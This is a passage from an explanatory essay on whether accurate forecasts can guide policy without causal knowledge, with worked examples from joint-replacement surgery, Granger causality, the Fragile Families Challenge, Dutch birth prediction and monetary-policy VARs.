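The last two columns come from a simulation of all of Medicare that reassigns operations from the riskiest patients to people with arthritis who qualified under Medicare's guidelines but had not had one. To be cautious, Kleinberg and colleagues chose these substitutes starting from the middle of the risk range instead of from the safest patients. Replacing the riskiest 10% would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and, at $15,000 each, redirect $158 million to people who live to benefit. But 38,533 high-risk patients who would not have died would have to wait, nearly four for every futile operation averted.

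The paper's text gives the death rate for the riskiest 1% as 56%, but its table gives 43.5%. A preliminary version of *Prediction Policy Problems* has the same mismatch. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also gives this group's share of all futile operations as 10%. With an overall death rate of 4.2%, that share fits a death rate of 43.5% in this group, whereas 56% would make the share 13%. The 56% may be a slip for the share who survived, which was 56.5%. If the table is right, most of the patients whom the model ranked as the worst prospects were still alive a year later.

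The lower rows of the table are also a reason for caution. If they are running totals, they imply that about 6% of patients in the second-riskiest tenth died, but about 10% of those in the third. A forecast that ranked patients properly would show a higher death rate in the second tenth than in the third, and the paper does not explain the reversal.

### What the payoff function already contains

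All of this takes π as known. In the umbrella example, this assumes the causal knowledge, which everyone has, that umbrellas keep people dry in the rain. Kleinberg and colleagues keep this knowledge out of the causation term by choosing rain as the outcome. If they had chosen wet clothes, the umbrella would have been a causal problem like the rain dance, although an easy one.

They do the same with surgery, where causal knowledge is harder to get. Y is survival, so the operation's effect on pain and movement is part of π, and they assume that this benefit is "well understood". The twelve-month cut-off also depends on causal knowledge, because they chose it after earlier studies had found substantial disability six months after surgery and improvement by twelve.

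To see how much depends on π, let V be the value of the operation to someone who survives the year, and C its burden in money and pain. For a patient whose chance of dying is p, the operation is worthwhile if (1 − p) × V is greater than C. If V is two and a half times C, the break-even risk is 60%, and surgeons should refuse none of the groups in the table. If V is only one and a half times C, the break-even risk is 33%, and surgeons should turn away the riskiest 5% as a group. The same forecast therefore supports opposite decisions about the riskiest patients, depending on how much good the operation does.

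Kleinberg and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the number of operations fixed and asking only who should get them. This removes C from the calculation, but the relative benefit to the two groups of patients still matters. The table implies that about 3% of the substitutes would die within the year, compared with 24.2% of the riskiest tenth. If all survivors gain equally, the swap is clearly worthwhile, because it raises the number of useful operations in every 100 from about 76 to 97. But if the high-risk patients who survive gain 28% more than the substitutes do, the swap achieves nothing. For the riskiest 1%, the break-even figure is about 70%. The argument is therefore fairly secure for the riskiest 1% and much less so for the 10% behind the headline figures.

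A footnote considers whether high-risk patients might benefit more. It reports that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for hip or knee pain do not vary significantly with predicted risk. These measures of joint trouble before surgery are evidence of need, but they do not show how much the operation helped. Measuring that would require comparing similar patients who did and did not have the operation.

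The substitutes raise a similar problem, because the simulation assumes that they would gain as much from surgery as the patients who had it. They qualified for surgery but did not have it, perhaps for good reason. Some may have declined, and in other cases a surgeon may have noticed something that insurance claims do not record. Equal benefit is therefore an identifying assumption, much like the assumption that tutored and untutored pupils were otherwise alike.

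The formula also requires that the operation leave Y unchanged, but surgery kills some patients. A quarter of all deaths in the year after surgery occur in the first month. Kleinberg and colleagues left these deaths out because they wanted to forecast how long patients would live apart from the effects of the operation. The choice is reasonable, but it relies on causal knowledge about how long the dangers of surgery last.

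For some patients the assumption probably fails after the first month too. Kleinberg and colleagues concede in the published paper, though not in the preliminary version, that some of the operations may not have been elective, for example after a fracture. A person with a broken hip cannot simply wait, and their survival may depend on the operation. *A comparison of comorbidity measures for predicting mortality*, which uses the joint registry for England and Wales, describes death within a year of elective replacement as very rare, so a group in which 43.5% die does not look like ordinary arthritis patients. If many of them had fractures, postponing their operations could be a serious mistake even if the model forecast their deaths accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues refer readers to a longer paper for alternative versions of the analysis.

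### From a prediction to a decision

Athey (2017), in *Beyond Prediction*, accepts that forecasting methods have been very productive, but sees "a number of gaps between making a prediction and making a decision". Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, reports that a forecast can identify joint replacement patients who will probably die too soon to benefit, but doesn't solve the much harder problem of ranking everyone else by how much they would benefit. In a 2019 chapter, Athey accepts that nearly everybody would agree to refuse a hip replacement to someone almost certain to die soon, or poverty aid to the rich. Beyond such cases, she argues, choosing whom to treat is a causal question and may require an experiment.

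Athey's other concerns apply even when a decision needs only a forecast. A model may rely on a pattern that does not last. If cats often appear with pianos in recent videos, a model may use the piano to recognise the cat, and then fail when people start filming dogs at pianos. This matters little to a technology company that refits its models every day, but it matters more to hospitals, which may use the same scoring model for years.

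Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) looked at eight cases of what they call predictive optimization, the use of forecasts about individuals to make decisions about them. The first recurring shortcoming they list is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

People can easily mistake a forecast for evidence about effects. *Advancing preoperative planning technology in total joint arthroplasty* describes another model that forecasts death within a year of a hip or knee replacement. Given one patient who died and one who did not, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 76% of the time. Kidney trouble, anaemia and low levels of the blood protein albumin all predict death. The study concludes that operating on older patients with these problems is hard to justify without first improving their condition. That may be sound medicine, but the forecast does not support it. Anaemia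 might predict death only because it is a sign of some other illness, in which case treating the anaemia would not make surgery safer. The study does warn against using the risk markers as strict reasons to refuse an operation.

Some of the other examples in *Prediction Policy Problems* fit its formula better than others. It mentions choosing which teacher to hire, which restaurants to inspect and whom to lend to, and helping workers plan their savings by forecasting how long they will be unemployed. Saving a little more each month probably has little effect on how soon a worker finds a job, so this case is close to the paper's umbrella example. But the paper also lists forecasting which young people are at highest risk, in order to direct help to them. That help is meant to change the outcome, so by the paper's own definition the causation term cannot be zero.

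Their bail example works for a different reason. Detaining a defendant changes whether that person commits a crime on the street before trial, but the judge knows this effect without a study, because a person in jail cannot commit one. Detention prevents exactly the crimes the defendant would have committed if released, so a forecast of those crimes is also a forecast of the effect. The prediction argument therefore extends to some actions that change the outcome a great deal, if their effect on it is already known. It does not extend to tutoring, because some tutored pupils still fail and nobody knows in advance which ones.

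Kleinberg and colleagues can fairly reply that their formula includes a causation term, which they never proposed to drop. They claim that if surgeons know from past research roughly what a new hip does for a patient, but not which patients will live long enough to benefit, better forecasts will improve decisions more than another study of hips would. The knowledge inside π can be approximate when the risks are extreme. High-risk patients who survive the year probably also have fewer years left than the substitutes, which lowers the value of their operations and strengthens the argument for the swap. Surgeons also already forecast survival, if only informally, whenever they decide whether to operate.

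They are less convincing when they infer that surgeons forecast badly. They point out that surgeons operated on high-risk patients while many eligible low-risk patients went without surgery. They argue that surgeons who predicted well, but operated too much because insurance paid, would have operated on the low-risk patients first. But surgeons would also pass over low-risk patients if they expected others to gain more, or if the low-risk patients preferred to wait. Ruling that out requires knowing who benefits from the operation.

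Mullainathan, who worked on both papers, acknowledges some of these limits. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2017), he and Spiess write that "machine learning is not enough" even for prediction problems, because past decisions determine what the data contain. Bail records, for example, include only the crimes of defendants whom judges released. The course slides *ML Applications* quote a 2017 paper on bail in which Kleinberg and others list "specifying the scope of payoff functions" among the requirements for getting real value from machine learning.

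## The case that forecasting success is a test of causal claims

Some researchers value forecasts as a check on causal claims. The sociologist Duncan Watts writes in *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, "Predictions do not imply causality but causality does imply predictions." On this view, a real cause should help to forecast its effect, so an explanation that forecasts nothing is suspect.

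### Explanations that only have to make sense

In *Common sense and sociological explanations*, Watts (2014) argues that when sociologists say they have explained something, they nearly always mean that they have found its cause, but they often accept an explanation because it makes people's behaviour understandable in terms of their motives and circumstances. This works tolerably well for a colleague we see every day, because we soon find out when we are wrong, but it works badly for crowds, markets and countries.

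Watts illustrates the problem with a model of riots by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In the model, 100 people stand in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person needs nobody else, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if somebody who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needed one, the first person riots alone and everyone else stays calm. A reporter would probably describe an angry mob in one square and a peaceful crowd with a single troublemaker in the other, and both accounts would sound right even though the crowds differ in only one person.

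Watts's remedy is to test explanations out of sample, as forecasting models are tested. He would prefer experiments where they are possible, but researchers cannot randomly assign revolutions to countries. He also thinks that critics who reject prediction as a standard define it too narrowly, because a prediction can be a probability and can concern past events that the researcher held back. In this broad sense, Watts calls prediction a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for a scientific explanation.

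Other fields have had the same argument. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, complained that psychologists' intricate theories of behaviour could do little to forecast it. Watts, Beck and colleagues, in *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality*, argue that social scientists should care about prediction even if they have no interest in forecasting the future.

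It is hard to set a pass mark for a forecasting test. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts forecast how widely Twitter posts would spread, using each poster's past record. Depending on which defensible choices they made, a researcher could call the forecasts "extremely accurate" or report that 60% of the variation remained unexplained. Even the best possible forecast may be poor. In what the paper calls "skill world", a book sells because of its quality, so anyone who could measure quality could forecast sales almost perfectly. In "luck world", sales depend almost entirely on chance, so a correct explanation of success would forecast badly, and even a perfect forecaster could do no better than predict average sales for every book.

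Turco and Zuckerman (2017), in *Verstehen for Sociology*, accepted much of Watts's criticism. They agreed that sociologists often settle for an account that offers *verstehen*, Max Weber's term for understanding people by identifying with them, without checking whether it is causally valid. But they disagreed with Watts's view that the aims of *verstehen* and causal validity conflict. Watts replied that they had partly misunderstood him and that their positions were closer than they thought.

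Haavelmo's example of the banks supports Turco and Zuckerman. The law linking inflation to rising interest rates would have passed any test on held-out data, but only someone who understood the banks' habit could have predicted when it would fail.

### Granger's definition

Economists already had a precise version of the forecasting test. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, used forecasting to define causation. Let X and Y be two series recorded over time, such as monthly sales and monthly advertising. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous month, and U − Y the same information without the history of Y. Write σ²(X | U) for the variance of the errors in the best possible forecast of X from U. Then Y causes X if:

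σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

In other words, Y causes X if leaving out the history of Y makes the best forecast of X worse. Nobody has all the information in the universe, so Granger replaced U with a chosen set of series. If the set contains only X and Y, an economist fits the equation

X(t) = a₁X(t−1) + a₂X(t−2) + … + b₁Y(t−1) + b₂Y(t−2) + … + error

and Y causes X, relative to that set, if any of the b's differs from zero. Economists often run this test in a vector autoregression, a system of such equations in which each series depends on the past of all of them.

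A test based on forecasting success can wrongly count a barometer as a cause of storms if it leaves out air pressure. Suppose storminess today, X, equals yesterday's fall in air pressure, A, plus chance. A barometer records Y, which is A plus a measurement error. A, the chance element and the measurement error vary independently from day to day, each with a variance of 1. The best forecast of storminess has an error variance of 2 without the barometer and 1.5 with yesterday's reading, so the barometer counts as a cause of storms relative to the set of X and Y. If we add air pressure itself to the set, the error variance falls to 1 with or without the reading, and the barometer no longer counts as a cause.

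Granger called this spurious causality and recommended widening the set. He gave an example with the same structure but two gauges, and wrote that neither would count as a cause if both were in the set. By his definition both would count, because two independent readings forecast better than one. In the example here, a second barometer would reduce the error variance from 1.5 to 1.33.

An analyst cannot tell from the data whether the set is wide enough, so Granger's test needs an identifying assumption too. Widening the set can also make the test miss a real cause. If the barometer were perfect, adding air pressure to its readings would not improve a storm forecast, so air pressure would no longer count as a cause of storms.

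Forecasts also succeed when the causation runs backwards. Towns with a lot of crime hire more police, so the number of officers helps to forecast crime. Granger relied on the rule that the future cannot cause the past. This rule excludes some of these mistakes, but it helps less when people act on their expectations. A firm that expects a good Christmas may advertise more in the autumn, and its advertising would forecast its sales even if the advertisements did nothing. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) applied Granger's definition to total advertising and consumer spending, judging their models by out-of-sample forecasts. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no effect on spending, and they found some evidence that spending affects advertising.

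### Causes that forecast almost nothing

Granger and Watts accept that things other than causes can forecast an outcome. Their claim that a real cause must help to forecast its effect is less certain than it sounds.

Judging causes by how much variance they explain can lead a researcher to dismiss useful ones. Suppose a trial gives extra lessons to half of its pupils by lottery, and the lessons raise test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable result for a school programme. If scores have a variance of 1 within each group, the difference between the groups adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01 to the total variance. Knowing who had the lessons explains 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1%, of the variance in scores. But if pupils fail when they score more than one standard deviation below the old average, the lessons cut the failure rate from 15.9% to 11.5%, which is about 4,400 fewer failures among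 100,000 pupils.

The result is similar for the school that tutors its weakest pupils. If it assigned tutors to half of its pupils by lottery, having a tutor would explain about 1.2% of the variance in who fails, even though tutoring cuts failure there by 8 percentage points.

Leaving out a real cause can even improve a forecast when data are scarce, as with the predictor that Kleinberg and colleagues dropped. Estimating the effect of the extra lessons from n pupils adds about 1/n to the expected squared error, while ignoring the lessons adds 0.01, so a forecaster with data on fewer than 100 pupils does better on average to ignore them. Shmueli made the same general point but still wanted researchers to report how well their explanatory models forecast, as a check on how far theory is from practice.

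Watts can answer the small-effect objection, though a thermostat is a harder case for him. He asks only that the outcome be more likely with the cause than without it. In a trial of 2,000 pupils, the effect of the lessons would be about 4.5 times its standard error, so the lessons would easily pass this test.

Imagine a house that would be as cold as the air outside if unheated, and a furnace that warms it by one degree for each unit of fuel. A perfect thermostat keeps the house at 20 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside, the furnace burns 20 units, and when it is 10 degrees, it burns 10. Because the indoor temperature never changes, it has no correlation with fuel use or the weather. Someone with only these records might conclude that the furnace does nothing and remove it.

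Records from a less effective thermostat are even more misleading. Suppose the thermostat supplies only 80% of the heat needed to bring the house to 20 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside, the furnace burns 16 units of fuel and the house reaches 16 degrees. When it is 10 degrees outside, the furnace burns 8 units and the house reaches 18. The records therefore show the house a quarter of a degree colder for each extra unit of fuel, although each unit makes it one degree warmer.

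The economist Milton Friedman compared the Federal Reserve to a thermostat. If a central bank offsets every shock to inflation, inflation stays steady, and the records contain no link between inflation and the bank's actions. Policy therefore seems to matter less as a government gets better at responding to events. Under Granger's definition, nothing else causes a constant temperature, because anyone can forecast it exactly from its own past and no other series can improve the forecast. Granger conceded that excluding such series might seem contrary to common sense, but he found it difficult to write a testable definition that included them.

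### Forecasting what an intervention will do

Turning off the furnace for a night would show whether fuel heats the house. If it does, the indoor temperature will fall to the outdoor temperature, and if it does not, the house will stay at 20 degrees. This suggests a forecasting test that still works when there is a thermostat, in which a causal claim must correctly forecast what happens when somebody intervenes. In Pearl's notation, the claim must get E[Y | do(X)] right, but it need not improve forecasts from records in which nobody intervened.

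The school could apply this test, without forecasting which pupils will fail, by giving tutors to 500 of its 1,000 pupils by lottery. If tutoring cuts failure by 8 points, about 60 of the tutored pupils and 100 of the others should fail. If the official who abolished tutoring read the records correctly, about 165 of the tutored pupils and 62 of the others should fail. Chance might change the difference between the groups by 20 or so, which is far too little to make it unclear which claim is right.

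Watts would probably not object to this version. He starts from the philosopher James Woodward's requirement that an explanation show what would have happened if things had been different, and he calls experiments the most straightforward way to check this. But he recommends forecasting held-out data when experiments are impossible. Held-out records from the house come from the same thermostat as the rest, so forecasting them accurately would seem to confirm the same mistake.

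Hofman, Watts and others (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, distinguished more clearly between forecasts made under unchanged conditions and forecasts of what happens when conditions change or somebody intervenes. They called for more research that both estimates causal effects and forecasts outcomes under such changes. This demand is stricter than Watts's original one, and fewer studies can meet it.

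### The Fragile Families Challenge

Most evidence on how well social scientists forecast people's lives comes from observational data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The data included 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine from sources including interviews with parents and teachers and tests of the children.

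Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance ("grit"), and whether the family had been evicted, was short of necessities, or had a main carer who had been laid off or taken job training. The organisers released these outcomes for half of the families and withheld the rest. They scored valid entries from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning, on the same unseen families. This design makes it hard to blame a poor result on one team's methods. The task was also easier than true forecasting, because the teams could learn from other children's outcomes at 15.

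The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from always predicting the average.

For comparison, the organisers had an expert choose four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. A simple regression on these four did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them helped little.

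*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* used the same survey to forecast 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each, and the median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in R² over a model with a single variable was 0.01. The poor forecasts for the six outcomes were therefore probably not due to an unlucky choice of outcomes.

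Some outcomes were much easier to forecast, with an R² of 0.62 for a teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. Even for height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the elaborate ones.

Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data. Salganik and colleagues list three ways to reconcile this apparent understanding with the poor predictions. Perhaps social scientists understand children's lives much less well than they thought. Perhaps prediction is a bad measure of understanding, which can come from careful description or from measuring effects. Or perhaps existing theories are correct but incomplete, because they do not explain why lives should be hard to predict.

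### Why lives are hard to forecast

Members of the same group later went back to some of the families to find out what the models had missed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 families, deliberately choosing many whose children's grades were far above or below the best prediction. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

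E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is everything recorded about a child by age nine, Y is the child's grades at 15 and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of grades among children whose records are identical. No algorithm can reduce it without different information. The second term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for children with those records.

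The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after age nine her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades fell. During the one term the survey asked about, a boy, Charles, attended an online school from the basement, where he played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15. His grades recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs. The survey let another girl report only that she was "not very close" to her mother, who treated her far worse than that answer suggests.

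These stories don't prove that the events caused the grades. Any family asked to explain a surprising result can probably find a reason, and Watts distrusts this kind of explanation. The interviewers tried to limit the problem by having someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview.

The formula also shows why more data may not help much. Records on more children reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More questions about each child may reduce irreducible error, but they make learning harder because they multiply the possible combinations of answers. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived.

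*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use registers covering all of the nearly 6 million residents aged 18 to 45, with information on income, education, housing and family ties going back to 1995. Others had only a survey, with known outcomes for 1,382 people.

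The scores, called F1, combine the share of actual parents a model found with the share of its predicted parents who had a child. The best register model scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its predicted parents had one. The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of the gap arose because more people in the survey sample had children, but the register model also did worse when the organisers tested both models on the same people. A language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories did no better than older methods. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people improved accuracy very little.

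The survey's main advantage was a question about whether people intended to have a child, and when. A model using only the answers to that question scored 0.64, higher than the best register model. The answers can be used to forecast births whether intentions cause births or only reflect the circumstances that do, but a ministry considering a campaign to persuade people to want children would need to know which is true.

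Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score a forecaster could reach. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance included how long conception takes, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. A forecaster who knew everything except these chance outcomes would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register population. This limit depends on the simulation's assumptions and leaves out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but most of it remains unexplained.

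### What low predictability says about a policy

Watts's slides distinguish questions about the effects of a cause, which ask what would happen if we did something, from questions about the causes of an effect, which ask why something happened. Poor forecasts count against an answer to the second kind of question if that answer is meant to be nearly complete. For example, the poor forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge count against the view that a child's recorded circumstances by age nine largely determine the child's grades at 15.

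Poor forecasts are much weaker evidence about what a policy would do. Suppose a Dutch subsidy raised the share of people who have a child within three years from 15% to 16%. If the government gave the subsidy to everybody in the age group, about 59,000 more people would have a child. If it instead gave the subsidy to half of them by lottery, knowing who had received it would explain about 0.02% of the variance in who had a child. A contest entrant would not notice if that variable were missing, yet researchers could use the lottery to estimate the effect quite precisely. As Lundberg and colleagues point out, researchers can estimate a group's average well even when the people within it vary a great deal.

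A cause that does not vary within a population explains none of the variance in outcomes. Nearly every Dutch child has clean drinking water, so clean water cannot help forecast which of them will fall ill, but removing it would make many of them ill. Seat belts protect drivers even though nobody can forecast which drivers will crash this year.

An accurate forecast also does not mean that an outcome is hard to change. A teacher could forecast with some confidence that a child who cannot see the board will do badly at reading, but a pair of glasses may be all the child needs.

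Low predictability matters to a government that wants to pick out individuals for help, because it will pick many who do not need help and miss many who do. Salganik and colleagues advise officials to check whether the accuracy they can achieve is good enough for the purpose, and whether a complex model does better than a simple one or an expert.

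## The case that a policy's effect can be measured without a full model

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Many economists think researchers can likewise often measure a policy's effect without knowing every step that produces it. They agree that a forecast of the outcome is not enough, because a government must know what the policy would change.

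A policy's effect is easiest to measure without a full model when somebody can run an experiment, as a school does when it assigns tutors by lottery. A central bank cannot do this because it has only one economy and cannot set a higher interest rate for half of it. Macroeconomists therefore search the historical record for times when policy changed for reasons unrelated to where the economy was heading, and these are hard to find.

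### A forecasting model with few assumptions

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, objected to the assumptions that large economic models used to separate buyers' behaviour from sellers', a more basic objection than Lucas's. To separate the two, economists look for something that moves only one side of a market, as the ministry did when it used expensive sugar to learn how people buy soft drinks. In Sims's example of how this can fail, a frost in Brazil cuts the supply of coffee, but it may also raise demand, because Americans who read about the frost may stock up before the price rises. The large models relied on a great many assumptions that something moved only one side, which Sims called "incredible". Sims (2011), in *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, his Nobel lecture, recalls a 1965 model with about 150 equations and only about 44 quarters of data.

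He proposed starting from the vector autoregression, or VAR, the system of forecasting equations that economists often use for Granger's test. With inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, the first equation is

inflation(t) = b₀ + b₁ inflation(t−1) + b₂ unemployment(t−1) + b₃ interest rate(t−1) + … + surprise(t)

and the other two have the same form. Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, fitted this VAR to American data from 1960 on and checked its forecasts for 1985 to 2000. Two years ahead, its typical error for unemployment was 0.78 percentage points, against 1.12 for a forecaster who assumed no change. For inflation two years ahead, it did no better than assuming no change.

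None of this requires a theory of the economy, but estimating the effect of a rise in interest rates does, because the forecast errors in the equations mix several causes. If the interest rate is above its forecast, the central bank may have changed its mind, or it may have reacted to an unexpected jump in prices the same month.

Suppose that surprises in inflation and in the interest rate each have a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.5. One possible explanation is that the bank reacts to inflation at once, while inflation reacts to the bank only in later quarters. In that case, a rate rise that isn't a response to inflation has no effect on inflation this quarter. Another is that inflation reacts to the interest rate at once, while the bank reacts to inflation only in later quarters. In that case, a one-point rate rise raises inflation by half a point this quarter. Both explanations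 fit the data equally well and give identical forecasts.

Christiano (2012), in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, counts the assumptions needed for any number of variables. With N variables, the data supply N(N + 1)/2 variances and covariances of the surprises, but N² unknown numbers link the surprises to their separate causes. With three variables, the data supply six numbers and there are nine unknowns, so the analyst has to supply three assumptions from outside the data.

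Early users of VARs often supplied the necessary causal assumptions by ordering the variables so that each could affect only those after it within the same quarter. Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, replied that such an ordering was itself theory. They argued that a VAR without theory can describe and forecast, but that using one to find a policy's effect requires a structural claim, and an ordering chosen for convenience may be no more believable than the assumptions Sims had rejected.

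The criticism was right, and researchers moved in its direction. Faust and Leeper (1997) recount that Sims and others proposed in 1986 to replace the orderings with restrictions they could defend on economic grounds. An analyst might assume, for example, that the bank cannot react to this month's output because statisticians have not yet published it. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, Sims (1986) argued that they are. He reasoned that any model used for decisions needs identifying assumptions, all of which are uncertain, but that a VAR lets an analyst measure the uncertainty.

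That uncertainty can be large. Stock and Watson assumed that the Federal Reserve sets its interest rate by a rule, raising it by 1.5 points for each point of extra inflation and cutting it by 1.25 for each point of extra unemployment. They counted any departure from the rule as an independent policy move. If the rule uses inflation and unemployment over the past year, a surprise one-point rise in the rate eventually lowers inflation by about 0.3 points and raises unemployment by about 0.2, mostly in the third year. If the rule uses forecasts for the year ahead, the same rise adds half a point to unemployment within a year, and inflation ends up half a point lower after six years. The same data therefore give a mild slowdown under one assumption and a sharp recession under the other.

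### The price puzzle

When economists first used VARs to measure the effect of monetary policy, they often found that inflation rose after an interest rate increase. Balke and Emery explain that this became known as the price puzzle because an unexpected tightening should bring prices down. Leeper and Roush (2003) found the puzzle in simple correlations, several kinds of VAR, and studies based on historical records of the Federal Reserve's decisions.

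In 1992 Sims suggested that central banks see inflation coming. They have information that the VAR lacks, and they raise rates because of it. To put invented numbers on this, let s be the pressure on prices, which the bank can see and the analyst cannot. Measure everything as a distance from its normal level:

interest rate = s + v

later inflation = s − 0.5 × interest rate

Here v is the part of the bank's decision that is unrelated to price pressure. Each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. But suppose s has a variance of 1 and v a variance of 0.25. As with the imperfect thermostat, an analyst who compares interest rates with later inflation will then find that inflation is 0.3 points *higher* for each extra point on the rate (a covariance of 0.375 divided by a variance of 1.25).

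If the analyst could record s, the puzzle would vanish and the estimate would equal the true effect, −0.5. Sims proposed adding commodity prices as a stand-in for s, since they tend to rise before other prices do. Suppose the stand-in is fairly accurate, equal to s plus an error with a variance of 0.25. The estimate then falls from 0.3 to about −0.06, which has the right sign but is only a ninth of the true effect. Removing the puzzle is therefore weak evidence that the remaining estimate is correct.

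In 1972 Sims found that money helped to forecast output but output did not help to forecast money, and he took this as support for Friedman's view that erratic monetary policy drives booms and slumps. When he added the interest rate to the VAR in 1980, most of money's forecasting power disappeared, and he withdrew the conclusion.

A more direct remedy is to remove the part of each rate change that the central bank's own forecasts explain and treat the rest as independent policy. James Cloyne and Patrick Hürtgen eliminated the price puzzle for the United Kingdom this way. *Anticipatory Monetary Policy and the 'Price Puzzle'* (2017), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that the same method failed on Australian data, where higher interest rates still seemed to raise inflation under a wide range of specifications. Cochrane (2023), a longstanding skeptic, called the empirical evidence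 for the standard account "ephemeral". Many economists are less pessimistic, but after four decades they still disagree about the size and timing of the effect.

### Ordinary policy and new rules

The Lucas critique implies that even a correct estimate might be useless, because people may behave differently once policy changes. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, called the critique "a cautionary footnote". He thought governments seldom adopt a permanent new rule that everybody understands. They make a decision, reconsider it a few months later, and often break their promises, so the public learns about policy mainly by watching what governments do. The measured effects of past decisions already include any changes in expectations that those decisions caused.

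His analogy was a tax on peanuts. As with the soft-drink tax, a government needs to know only the combined response of buyers and sellers. In the same way, it doesn't need to separate out how people form their expectations.

The argument suits decisions that resemble past ones. In his Nobel lecture, Sims described a way to check the resemblance. An analyst can simulate a policy by feeding the VAR the sequence of policy surprises that would produce it, then look at how large those surprises are. If they would be extremely unlikely by past standards, the past data contain little evidence about that policy's effects. A new policy rule is harder to evaluate because it would change what people expect for years ahead. Stock and Watson thought that evaluating one required a complete model of the economy.

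### Building a new rule out of old surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proved that under certain assumptions a policy's effect can be measured without a full model. They use two kinds of policy surprise, an immediate change in interest rates and news today about a later change. The example below follows their two-period case with invented numbers.

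An oil shock raises inflation by 3 points this year and 1.5 points next year, under a central bank rule of raising the interest rate by half the rise in inflation. What would have happened if the rule had been to raise the rate one for one with inflation? Past data show that a surprise one-point rate rise for this year only lowers inflation by 0.5 points this year and has no effect afterwards. Announcing a one-point rate rise for next year lowers inflation by 0.6 points this year, because people prepare for it, and by 0.5 points next year.

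Let a be the size of the surprise this year and b the size of the rise announced for next year. The new rule holds in both years if

1.5 + a = 3 − 0.5a − 0.6b

0.75 + b = 1.5 − 0.5b

The left sides are interest rates and the right sides are inflation. The second equation gives b = 0.5, and the first then gives a = 0.8.

| | Rate, year 1 | Inflation, year 1 | Rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
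| Oil shock, existing rule | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Surprise rise of 0.8 now | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Announced rise of 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

McKay and Wolf prove that the bottom row shows what would have happened under the new rule. Households and firms base their decisions on the interest rates they expect, not on the reasons for them. In both cases they expect 2.3 and then 1.25 from the start, so they make the same decisions.

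This is how the result avoids the Lucas critique. An earlier method by Sims and Tao Zha does not avoid it, because it uses only surprises about present policy. It would impose the new rule with a surprise rise of 1 point in year 1, giving inflation of 2.5, and another surprise in year 2. People in year 1 would not know that the second rise was coming, so the method would miss the 0.3-point reduction in inflation that this knowledge causes.

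The theorem needs two main assumptions. Effects must be linear, so that a two-point rise in the interest rate does twice as much as a one-point rise, and a rise does the same in a boom as in a slump. Policy must also affect people only through the current and expected path of the interest rate. Most business-cycle models meet the second condition, but Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve does not, because a new rule changes what its sellers can infer from prices. McKay and Wolf also assume that people understand the new rule and believe it. They warn against using the method for changes that alter the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target, so economists could not have used it to evaluate a plan to hold unemployment at 3% permanently.

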